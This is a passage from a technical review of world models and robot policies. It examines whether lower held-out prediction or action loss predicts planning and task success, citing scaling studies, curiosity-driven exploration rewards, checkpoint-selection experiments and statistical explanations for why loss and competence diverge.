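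Besnier and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each model's progress during training. The curve's floor fell from 0.147 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the one with 1.1 billion parameters. All the models predicted the same kind of footage, so the unpredictability of traffic can't explain the difference. The floor of a fitted curve includes what a model of that size can't learn as well as what no model could predict.

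Another of their experiments shows how an average loss can hide a shortage of rare events. They cut the pool of distinct footage from 5,500 hours to 55 and showed a 135-million-parameter model the same clips more often. The held-out loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, so by this measure repeated footage was almost as good as new footage. But the smaller pool contains roughly a hundredth as many near-collisions, which barely affect the average, like the warning lamp in the earlier example.

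#### Robots

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind for robot world models, *RoboJEPA* (October 2026). They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Every predictor used the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, so their feature losses are comparable. They measured loss as the average absolute error over nine-step rollouts in scenes the models hadn't seen.

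The usual power law fitted less well than one whose exponent changes with scale:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

Zholus and colleagues fitted both forms to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used the fits to predict the loss of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. The second form's error was 0.0006 on real-robot recordings and 0.0014 on simulated kitchens, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the usual form.

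The two curves give very different estimates of the irreducible error:

| Recordings | Floor, usual power law | Floor, changing exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot (DROID) | 0.182 | 0.218 |
| Simulated kitchens (RoboCasa) | 0.075 | 0.171 |

At the largest amount of computation used, both curves put the loss in the simulated kitchens at slightly under 0.2. Under the usual law, further scaling could remove more than half of that loss, but under the other, the model has almost reached its minimum loss. The second law has better support because it predicted the larger models' losses more accurately, and a third curve with a different formula gave nearly the same minimums. Still, all of these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data.

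The fitted floor moved again when the researchers switched from two-step rollouts to ten-step rollouts and sharper images for the last part of training. Both the loss and the floor fell substantially. If the first floor had been irreducible, no change of method could have lowered it for the same prediction problem. Zholus and colleagues describe their models as close to saturation under their current training and data, which is a weaker claim than calling the remaining error unpredictable.

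#### What a smooth curve leaves open

A power law that correctly predicts the loss of larger models is good evidence that loss will keep following the same trend for a while, given the same kind of data and method. It doesn't show which aspects of the scene the model is learning at any point. Pearce and colleagues suggest that a world model first learns basic shapes and colours, then textures and physics, then rare interactions between objects, and finally the behaviour of other agents. If so, the model may learn most of what an agent needs during the last small improvements in loss.

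The robot results fit that suggestion. In the simulated kitchens, the fitted loss curve falls smoothly from about 0.28 at $10^{20}$ operations to 0.24 at $10^{21}$ and 0.20 at $10^{22}$. Planners could move the robot's hand to a target from about $10^{20}$ operations, and do so while holding an object from about $3 \times 10^{20}$. They began to get around obstacles at about $10^{21}$, but no model could push an object towards a target until about $10^{22}$. The obstacle and pushing results come from the models trained on longer rollouts, whose loss curve is equally smooth. Nobody could have identified these thresholds from either curve without testing the skills.

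### Rewarding an agent for what it learns

An agent can also use its prediction loss as a reward for exploring, so that it seeks out places where its predictions fail. The simplest rule, used in Schmidhuber's 1990 design, sets the reward equal to the prediction error. This works while the errors come from things the agent has not yet learned. But on the random screen the squared error stays at 0.25 forever, so the agent can keep collecting that reward by watching the screen.

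Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed rewarding improvement in predictions. The system estimated how reliable its predictions were in each situation, and its controller received reward when that reliability rose. In a small artificial world with some unpredictable parts, this method trained the model better than random exploration did.

If $e_i$ is the prediction error at step $i$, a simple formula for learning progress compares the average of the last $n$ errors with the average of the $n$ before them:

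$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=t-2n+1}^{t-n} e_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} e_i$$

The table applies both rewards to an agent that can choose between a few activities.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the random screen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Facing a blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning to push a block | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
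| Pushing a block after mastering it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error chooses the screen, while one rewarded for progress chooses the block until it has learned to predict it. The second agent may watch the screen briefly at first, because its predictions can still improve. If its new model expects a nearly black screen, with a brightness of 0.1, its average error is 0.41, and learning to predict grey lowers this to 0.25. After that the error stops falling, so the agent gets no more reward from the screen and stops watching it.

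If the agent applies the formula to all its experience at once, it can register progress without learning anything. For example, turning from the screen to the wall lowers the error from 0.25 to zero. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, solved this problem by dividing situations into regions and measuring progress separately in each. They tested the method on a robot dog on a play mat with objects to bite and bash. The robot moved on by itself from unfocused movements to more specific ones, such as biting the object that could be bitten.

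Another way is to keep an old copy of the model and compare the two copies on the same new frames:

$$r_t = \ell(\theta_{\text{old}};\, o_t) - \ell(\theta_{\text{new}};\, o_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss on a frame. Moving to an easier place doesn't count as progress, because it lowers the loss of both copies. The new copy must not have trained on these frames, or memorising coin flips would count as progress. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) used this comparison with an old copy that slowly follows the new one. The method let an agent in a simulated room ignore random movement and attend to things whose behaviour it could learn.

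#### Curiosity on a large scale

Many researchers kept the simpler error reward because progress is difficult to measure with large networks. Progress is a small difference between two noisy averages, so noise can hide it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with the error reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents often scored well above random play. In many games, doing well leads to new scenes and dying sends the player back to a familiar start, so high scores partly reflect the games' design.

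The researchers measured the error in several feature spaces, including the output of a fixed network with random weights. Random features did surprisingly well. One advantage is that they never change, so a fall in the error can't come from a change in the target. Features learned by inverse dynamics transferred better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

They also built the random screen in a simulated maze, giving agents a television and an action that changed its channel at random. The agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, although some still got there after long training.

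Random network distillation, a method from 2018, avoids part of this problem by changing what the agent predicts. A network is trained to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on the current frame. That output depends only on the frame, so the target is deterministic, and a screen with just two pictures soon produces too little prediction error to reward the agent for watching. A television with endless new pictures can still produce enough error to keep the agent watching.

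#### Curious Representation Learning

These agents used prediction error mainly to explore. *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence* (Du, Gan and Isola, 2021) used the same idea to collect training images for an encoder. Its agent moved through simulated copies of real buildings. The encoder learned contrastively, by matching two views of the same image among views of other images, and the agent earned reward for images that the encoder matched poorly.

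At first the agent earned reward by standing still. This made all its pictures identical, so the encoder couldn't tell the right match from the wrong ones and its loss was as high as possible. The researchers changed the reward to depend only on how differently the encoder represented the two matching views. The agent then explored about as widely as one rewarded explicitly for visiting new places.

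The loss curves again show why losses on different data aren't comparable. The encoder trained on the curious agent's pictures had a higher loss than those trained on pictures from random movement or the place-counting agent. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained new agents to find the spot shown in a photograph.

| Source of the encoder | Success (%) | Path-weighted success |
|---|---|---|
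| None (trained from scratch) | 3.9 | 0.021 |
| Random network distillation | 2.9 | 0.016 |
| Random movement | 5.4 | 0.029 |
| Counting visited places | 5.7 | 0.028 |
| Curious agent | 5.8 | 0.032 |

The last column gives more credit for short routes. The curious agent's encoder had a higher loss because its pictures were more varied and harder to match, but it did slightly better on that measure and about equally well in plain success. The differences between the three contrastive encoders are small, and all success rates are very low, so the experiment is better evidence that a higher loss needn't mean worse features than that curiosity produces better ones. Random network distillation did worse than no pre-training, which suggests that an error can be useful for guiding exploration without being good for training an encoder.

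Later work has also measured progress on tasks instead of progress in prediction. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent to estimate how quickly its success rate was improving on different goals, and to practise the goals with the most progress. Rewarding an agent for better predictions does not tie its learning to a task in this way, so it may spend its time learning the pattern of a carpet, which is complicated and entirely predictable but of no use for pushing a block.

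## Does a lower prediction loss mean better task performance?

To test whether lower prediction loss goes with better task performance, researchers measure the held-out loss of many models, let an agent act with each one, and correlate loss with success. A correlation of −1 means that success always rises as loss falls, and 0 means that loss does not predict success. A negative correlation therefore supports choosing models by their loss. But more data or a larger network may lower the loss and also raise success, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other. The most informative studies change the prediction error deliberately and then test the agent.

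### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem. Its agents planned with a learned model of the environment, but they received exact positions and speeds instead of images. Training maximized the probability the model assigned to the recorded next states, without regard to reward. The planner then chose the actions with the highest predicted reward.

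The researchers gathered 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They scored each model's predictions on expert recordings, on the agent's own experience, and on samples spread over all possible states. On expert recordings, models that predicted better tended to earn more reward. This trend weakened as the data covered more situations, and there was no clear trend on the samples from all possible states.

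They also tested the cart's planner after every epoch of training. With some model types, reward peaked and then declined while the validation loss was still improving.

Their most direct test started from a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of 180. A search program then adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the weights, to make the planner fail without lowering the likelihood of the model's predictions. Reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. A low loss therefore can't guarantee good control. But the program was designed to find such a model, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

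Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the work that followed in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They summarise it as showing that a model's accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to.

### Better pictures and better scores

Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) presented opposing evidence in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*. They trained world models on camera images from seven simulated control tasks and used the same random-search planner with every model. To vary the prediction error, they built two designs in several sizes. One computed each new frame from earlier frames, and the other predicted a representation and decoded it. The table gives the correlation between each kind of error and the agent's final score.

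| Task | Image error, frame model | Reward error, frame model | Image error, latent model | Reward error, latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | −0.96 | −0.09 | −0.92 | 0.17 |
| Cartpole, swing up | −0.94 | −0.69 | −0.74 | 0.72 |
| Cartpole, balance | −0.93 | −0.85 | −0.81 | 0.93 |
| Walker, walk | −0.72 | 0.94 | −0.26 | −0.84 |
| Reacher | −0.36 | 0.63 | −0.88 | 0.25 |
| Finger, spin | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
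| Ball in cup | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.75 |

On the first three tasks, models that predicted images better scored clearly higher. The ball-in-cup results are uninformative because nearly every version scored close to the maximum of 1,000. That limit doesn't explain the frame model's results on finger spinning, where scores varied a lot between sizes but didn't track image error. Model size also changed along with error, and a larger model may plan better for reasons other than more accurate image prediction.

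On several tasks, agents whose models predicted reward worse scored higher. Babaeizadeh and colleagues suspect that exploration explains this. Each agent collected its own training data, so a model with optimistic errors could lead its agent to new places, where it would collect better data. To remove this effect, they trained five designs on the same pooled recordings. Lower reward error then went with higher scores on five of the seven tasks, and the correlation between error and score was −0.98 on the cheetah task. The best designs in this setting were often not the best when each agent gathered its own data.

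The researchers also gave the planner the true simulator, which makes no prediction errors. On some tasks, such as balancing the pole, agents with learned models still scored higher. The planner plans only a short way ahead, so even perfect predictions don't always produce the best actions.

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found nearly the opposite ranking of the two errors. It compared agents that used frozen, pretrained encoders with agents that learned their encoders from scratch, using the world-model systems DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Error in predicting the next representation correlated weakly with performance ($r = -0.22$, $p = 0.4$). Reward error correlated much more strongly ($r = -0.66$, $p = 0.004$).

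Reward prediction error may be the better indicator partly because reward has the same units for every agent, while representation error doesn't. The researchers also measured both errors on a pendulum task and compared them with performance on other tasks. An agent that learns without reward can't use this indicator because it has no reward predictions to check.

### Measuring a latent model's error in physical units

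To test whether prediction error matters for a JEPA, one first needs an error that means the same thing for different models. Joshua Cheung and Zhang He built one for *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (October 2026). Their measure uses a frozen decoder:

1. Train a small network, the decoder $D$, to read the true positions and angles from the encoder's vectors for real frames. Then freeze it.
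2. Apply $D$ to the vector of the real next frame, and call its error $E_{\text{repr}}$. The predictor plays no part in this error.
3. Apply $D$ to the predicted vector, and call its error $E_{\text{pred}}$.
4. Subtract: $E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}$. A perfect predictor has an excess of exactly zero, however poor the decoder is.

Each error is a squared error divided by the variance of the quantity, so always guessing the average gives about 1. These are the values for the publicly released LeWorldModel checkpoints:

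| Environment | $E_{\text{repr}}$ | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | $E_{\text{excess}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.0026 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 |
| TwoRoom | 0.00003 | 0.0102 | 0.0101 |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.2442 | 0.2449 | 0.0007 |

Almost all the error on TwoRoom comes from the predictor. On Cube, even a perfect predictor would leave almost all of the error, so $E_{\text{pred}}$ is a very poor measure of prediction there. The Cube predictor also does worse than assuming that everything keeps moving at its current speed.

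The decoder was trained only on vectors of real frames, so it might be inaccurate on predicted ones. Cheung and He therefore also measured the distance between predicted and real vectors, which doesn't involve the decoder. On Push-T, this distance and the excess error had a correlation of 0.85 across checkpoints, and the main results were the same with either measure.

### Fifteen checkpoints on Push-T

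Cheung and He trained the released Push-T model for five more epochs, in three runs with different random seeds, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They tested each checkpoint by using it to plan towards 50 test goals, with three planner seeds. The last column covers only episodes in which the block started in an area where training recordings were sparse.

| Extra epochs | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | Success (%) | Success in sparse areas (%) |
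|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 94.4 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 93.6 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 94.7 | 87.5 |

The first extra epoch cut the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 points. Over the next four epochs, the error fell another 11%, falling in every training run, but success rose only 0.2 points. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

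Adding the starting checkpoint changes the correlation to −0.88. The other checkpoints form a tight cluster with similar errors, while the starting checkpoint lies far away, with a much higher error and a lower success rate. A line from the cluster to such a distant point will fit well however error and success rate are related within the cluster. In the averages above, the starting checkpoint alone accounts for about four fifths of the covariance in the correlation. It is also counted three times, because all three training runs began from it.

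Both numbers are correct. The −0.88 shows that the error could be used to distinguish the starting model from the improved ones, but the −0.010 shows that it couldn't be used to rank the improved ones. A loss may thus be a reasonable guide early in training, while large mistakes are disappearing, and a poor one later, when developers usually choose between checkpoints. "Early" is relative here, since the starting model had already finished its normal training.

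The flat stretch doesn't prove that prediction accuracy stopped mattering after the first epoch. During that epoch, success rose 4.4 points as the error fell by 0.00107. At the same rate, the later fall of 0.00026 would have added only about one point, which 50-episode tests could easily have missed. Still, choosing between the later checkpoints by their error wouldn't have improved success by an amount these tests could detect.

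Another possible explanation is a ceiling, since an agent that already succeeds 94% of the time has little room to improve. Cheung and He checked this by dividing the table into 64 squares and counting how often the block appeared in each during training. From the squares where it appeared least often, the starting model succeeded 80% of the time, leaving plenty of room to improve. Success there jumped after the first epoch and then stopped rising. This group has only 40 trials for the starting model, so the small ups and downs are not meaningful, but a ceiling is unlikely to explain why success stopped rising.

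They also retrained the model with more examples from the sparse squares, raising their share of the sample from 27% to 44%. One measure of prediction error in those squares fell by 6.7%, but planning from them didn't detectably improve.

### A 93% cut that bought nothing

The same extra training had very different effects in the other environments. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Environment | Change in $E_{\text{pred}}$ | Change in success (points) |
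|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | −93.1% | −0.7 [−4.2, +3.1] |
| Push-T | −39.7% | +4.9 [+1.1, +8.9] |
| OGBench-Cube | −0.3% | +1.1 [−4.7, +6.7] |

On TwoRoom, the typical one-step error fell from about 10% of the spread in the dot's positions to less than 3%, but the agent planned no better. It still failed about one time in seven, so there was room for improvement. Something other than one-step accuracy was probably causing those failures.

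The same percentage cut in prediction error can help planning more in one environment than in another. Removing 93% of an error that was already harmless should change nothing, while a smaller cut to a harmful error may help a lot. The table therefore shows that the size of an improvement in prediction isn't enough to tell how much planning will improve, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

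This experiment also shows why controls matter. Cheung and He originally added a training term that made the encoder represent physical positions, and the prediction error on TwoRoom fell by 92%. But it fell by 93% after the same number of epochs without the term, so the reduction can't be credited to the term.

### How noisy the planning tests are

A model's success rate can vary with the planning seed alone, so a small improvement after changing the model may be noise. Cheung and He tested the unmodified starting models with different planning seeds. Success ranged from 84% to 96% on Push-T, from 82% to 88% on TwoRoom, and from 58% to 84% on Cube. The 26-point range on Cube is more than five times the largest improvement in their experiment.

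Some of this is the ordinary luck of small samples. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time will, over 50 independent episodes, have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. On Cube the measured figure was 13.1 points, although an estimate from so few seeds is itself rough.

Noise of this size can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. On Cube, one retrained model beat the original by 6 points with one planning seed, lost by 4 with another and won by 6 with a third, so testing with only the second seed would have given the opposite result. Testing both models with the same seeds and episodes and comparing them pair by pair removes the noise they share. This is why Cheung and He could detect the gain of 4.9 points on Push-T.

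### Accuracy where the planner goes

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models of the LeWorldModel type trained on TwoRoom and Push-T, with three seeds for each setting. Some models learned from single-step predictions and others from longer rollouts. Across all runs, the rank correlation between held-out prediction loss and success was 0.024. On Push-T, three models trained on single steps had similar losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%.

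The researchers then scored the models on the states that the planner's candidate actions would reach, comparing each predicted rollout with what really happened. Higher scores meant better predictions, and the rank correlation between score and success was 0.62, so better predictions tended to go with more success. This fits their theorem, which bounds a planner's shortfall by its errors in judging the plans it considers. It's also a little like Lambert and colleagues' result, where whether accuracy appeared to matter depended on which recordings were used.

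The loss was no better for choosing a checkpoint within a run. In one run, validation loss was lowest at epoch 10, when success was 90%, but success had been 98% at epoch 9. An eight-point gap isn't much more than the noise Cheung and He measured on the same task, so this example is weak evidence. You et al. report that a selection rule based on the new score did no better than choosing models by their success.

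The distance to the goal also matters. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, compared three checkpoints on identical episodes. For nearby goals, checkpoints with lower one-step error planned better. For goals 100 steps away, the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error planned worst. The checkpoints also differed in how many past frames they received, so prediction accuracy may not be the cause of the differences in planning.

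A model's usefulness for choosing actions can fade quickly as the target gets further away. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) used 2,958 recorded real-robot episodes to test whether models rate the actions the robot took higher than alternatives. The version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input did so for targets one step ahead, but was close to chance at ten steps. In simulation, predictions stayed informative over longer distances as long as the model predicted every step up to the target. The paper concludes that researchers should compare prediction and planning at the same rollout length, which most one-step losses don't allow.

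### A withdrawn claim

If the loss can't identify the best checkpoint, another statistic might, without having the agent act. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, at first claimed to have found one. Their world model learned to land a simulated spacecraft from 872 human-piloted episodes, with eight numbers as input instead of images. In one training run, the planner's average score rose to about 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving.

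Their statistic measured, roughly, how much of the reward prediction depends on things that later observations could reveal. In that run, it correlated with the score at −0.71. When the researchers repeated the analysis on more runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

They then screened 108 summaries of measurements that don't require the agent to act. The best had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome across 17 runs, but chance alone can produce a best result of about that size when so many candidates are tested on so few runs. On twelve new runs, its correlations were −0.17 and −0.09. None of the 108 passed a test that corrected for the number tried.

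Five of eight runs with identical code but different seeds collapsed, and one seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. In a comparison of five runs, the one with the worst late validation loss had by far the best score. No run collapsed on a second task, moving a simulated arm to a target, so the problem isn't universal. But even a strong correlation from a single training run isn't enough to justify a selection rule.

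### Action-prediction loss and robots

A cloned policy seems to have less room for mismatch, because its loss measures how well it predicts the actions themselves. In practice, the loss is at least as misleading. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), widely known as the robomimic study, compared checkpoints of the same policy in simulation:

| Task | Best checkpoint (%) | Checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (%) |
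|---|---|---|
| Square | 80.7 | 2.7 |
| Transport | 64.0 | 0.7 |

Validation loss reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300, but task performance peaked much later. These gaps are far too large to be noise, and adding more validation data didn't help.

Newer robot policies show the same pattern. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) adapted a large pretrained model to move chess pieces. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the robot's success rate in simulation was still 0%. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%. Action error, measured directly, didn't predict success much better. At about 79,000 updates, models trained on five different amounts of data all had errors of 22 to 24 millimetres. After a final phase of training at a falling learning rate, their success rates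 ranged from 8% to 48%.

*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) tested policies for inserting a connector with real robot hands. The correlation between a policy's best validation loss and its insertion rate was +0.08 ($p = 0.72$). In most types of policy, the loss reached its minimum within 250 epochs and then rose. Policies that inserted the connector almost every time had loss curves of the same shape as one that succeeded in 36% of trials.

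#### One arm, 930 attempts

The most detailed study of this kind, Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), used a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their performance in 930 attempts on the real arm.

The training losses of these policies aren't comparable, so Cowling also measured action error, the average difference between a policy's actions and the demonstrator's. The table gives the rank correlation between action error and success. Diffusion Policy appears twice because one version was trained on demonstrations without the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved.

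| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Training on more demonstrations lowers action error and raises success, which alone is enough to produce the correlations in the "all checkpoints" column. Those correlations are therefore not good evidence for choosing a checkpoint by its action error. Among checkpoints that learned from the same demonstrations, none of the correlations differed significantly from zero, so the error gave no detectable information about success beyond the number of demonstrations.

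Across types of policy trained with 200 demonstrations, lower action error went with lower success, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between the two. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This comparison isn't quite fair, because Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it executes before replanning, from 24 to 100, and errors grow over more steps. Only SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ were scored over the same number of steps. Their errors were almost equal, 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ 73%.

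Almost the whole gap came from attempts in which the arm never moved. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's attempts, 96% of Diffusion Policy's, and none of $\pi_{0.5}$'s. The room was dimmer than during the recordings, which made the arm less likely to start. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. When the arm did start, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ 73%. Among those attempts, SmolVLA's action error also correlated strongly with success (−0.81), though the number of demonstrations may again explain much of this.

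During training, loss and action error sometimes moved in opposite directions. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the held-out loss rose two- to fivefold from the first saved checkpoint, while action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Their loss averages over every level of noise, but the robot carries out only the fully denoised action. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every one of these runs a tenth of the way through. Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the arm, so this study can't show whether success rose as action error fell.

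#### Games where the loss does track the score

Evidence from imitation learning in games is more favourable. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) trained agents to predict a skilled player's next action in Atari games and in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. The agents' average score improved smoothly as the prediction loss fell.

This is consistent with the robot results. A scaling study compares models ranging from small and barely trained to large and well trained, so their losses differ widely. Cowling's comparison between 12 and 200 demonstrations is similar, and there too lower error went with higher success. Neither comparison shows that we can use the loss to choose the better of two similar models.

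### Training on the wrong outcomes

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether better prediction causes better task performance by corrupting the prediction target, though they used a language model in text environments instead of a visual agent. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they rewarded the model for predicting what it would observe after an action. They trained one version on the true outcomes and another on real observations from different moments. When given a list of possible actions, the untrained model succeeded on 11.5% of single attempts, compared with 37.3% for the model trained on true outcomes and 34.6% for the one trained on wrong outcomes. Yet the model trained on wrong outcomes predicted correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 57% for the one trained on true outcomes and 46% before training.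 Even random rewards raised success to 30.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from other effects of training, such as getting stuck in loops less often. Without these controls, it would have been attributed to better prediction. A visual encoder learns its features from the prediction target, so wrong targets might harm it much more.

### The pattern across studies

The results depend heavily on how the compared models differ.

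| Difference between models | Did lower error go with success? | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | Strongly on some visual tasks, not on others | Babaeizadeh and colleagues |
| Number of demonstrations | Yes, but no better than counting the demonstrations | Cowling |
| First extra epoch of training | Yes, on Push-T | Cheung and He |
| Later epochs | Not detectably | Cheung and He |
| Random seed only | No | You and colleagues; Cowling |
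| Type of policy | The reverse | Cowling |

Simple statistics explain part of this. Suppose differences in loss cause success to vary with a standard deviation of $a$ points, and everything else, including luck in the test, adds an independent variation of $b$ points. The correlation between loss and success is then

$$r = -\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

With $b = 5$, $r$ is $-0.89$ for a wide range of models ($a = 10$) and $-0.20$ for a narrow range ($a = 1$), even though the underlying effect of the loss is the same in both cases. We therefore can't assume that high correlations from scaling studies, or from *LeJEPA*'s comparison of loss with classification accuracy, also apply to a choice between two good checkpoints.

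Narrow ranges and noise don't explain every case where a lower loss fails to improve performance. On TwoRoom, the error fell by 93% and planning didn't improve. In robomimic, the checkpoint with the lowest loss almost never succeeded, although a later one usually did. In Cowling's comparison, the policy with the lowest action error mostly left the arm motionless. In these cases the error didn't reflect whatever was limiting the agent, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't have helped.

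When a world model used in planning shows a large drop in error on a fixed target, the new version may well be better and is worth testing. Even a rising validation loss is no reason to stop training a cloned policy. When two models have nearly the same error, comparing them requires running both on the task. On a task as noisy as Cube, a single run of 50 episodes won't be enough to tell them apart.

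## Why prediction loss and competence come apart, and what to measure instead

Objective mismatch, the gap between what a held-out loss measures and what a planner needs from the model, has several causes.

### The planner leaves the recordings

Recordings cover the states that a demonstrator or a script reached, but a planner also simulates random plans that lead elsewhere. You et al. distinguish two cases. If the planner reaches only states that occur in the recordings, but reaches some of them up to $w$ times as often, the model's average error during planning is at most $w$ times its average error on the recordings. Suppose the block is near a corner in 1% of recorded frames but in half of the frames the planner simulates. Then $w = 50$, and a held-out loss of 0.002 allows an average error of up to 0.1. If the planner reaches states that never occur in the recordings, the loss sets no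 limit on the error, because a model can be exact on every recorded frame and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere.

You et al. conclude that the correlation between loss and success must then approach zero. That is too strong, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't rule out a correlation. In Cheung and He's Push-T experiment, the first extra epoch of training both lowered the error and raised success.

Average prediction error can mislead even when the states are familiar. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, studied a simulated quadrotor that uses a learned model of its own motion to plan a path around obstacles. They gave the model slightly wrong values for the quadrotor's mass and thrust. Errors of 10% in one direction cut success from 69% to 18%, and errors in the other direction cut it to 8%. The median prediction error was lower in the second direction, even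 though the quadrotor succeeded less often. The largest prediction errors were greater in that direction, and they probably explain the lower success rate because a few very bad predictions are enough to cause a crash.

### Every feature counts the same

Squared error adds up the mistakes in all components of a prediction, but only some of them can change which plan looks best. Let two plans end at $z_1$ and $z_2$, let $g$ be the goal, and let the model add the same error $c$ to both endpoints. The difference between their predicted costs is

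$$\lVert z_1 + c - g\rVert^2 - \lVert z_2 + c - g\rVert^2 = \lVert z_1 - g\rVert^2 - \lVert z_2 - g\rVert^2 + 2c\cdot(z_1 - z_2)$$

The error matters only through the last term, which measures how far $c$ points along the difference between the plans. Take endpoints $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and the goal $(0.4, 0)$, so that the first plan is better:

| Error $c$ | Squared error | Predicted cost, plan 1 | Predicted cost, plan 2 | Chosen plan |
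|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 (right) |
| $(0, 5)$ | 25 | 25.16 | 25.36 | 1 (right) |
| $(-0.2, 0)$ | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2 (wrong) |

An error of 25 does no harm here, while an error of 0.04 reverses the choice.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tested this on real models by repairing one component of the prediction error at a time and re-ranking the same candidate plans. Across four model families and four tasks, repairing the component that made up most of the squared error did not always improve the ranking most.

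Sometimes the task doesn't need more accurate prediction. Min and colleagues compared four models of a quadrotor whose median position error, one second ahead, ranged from 2.6 to 32.8 centimetres, but each succeeded in 68 or 69 of 100 scenes. Many of the crashes came from misjudging the distance to obstacles. When the researchers supplied the true distances, crashes fell from 21 to 4 with one model and from 16 to 4 with another, although most of the flights that no longer crashed ran out of time instead. Accuracy still helped with speed, which the success rate doesn't measure. On flights that both completed, the least accurate model took 1.4 seconds longer than one of the learned models.

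### Errors grow along a rollout

Most losses measure one step, but a plan takes several. Let $e_k$ be the error after $k$ steps. Each further step transforms the error already present and adds a new one:

$$e_{k+1} = A e_k + \varepsilon_k$$

If every new error has size $\varepsilon$ and the dynamics multiply old errors by a factor $a$, the total after $H$ steps can reach $\varepsilon(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{H-1})$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that gives:

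| Factor $a$ | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

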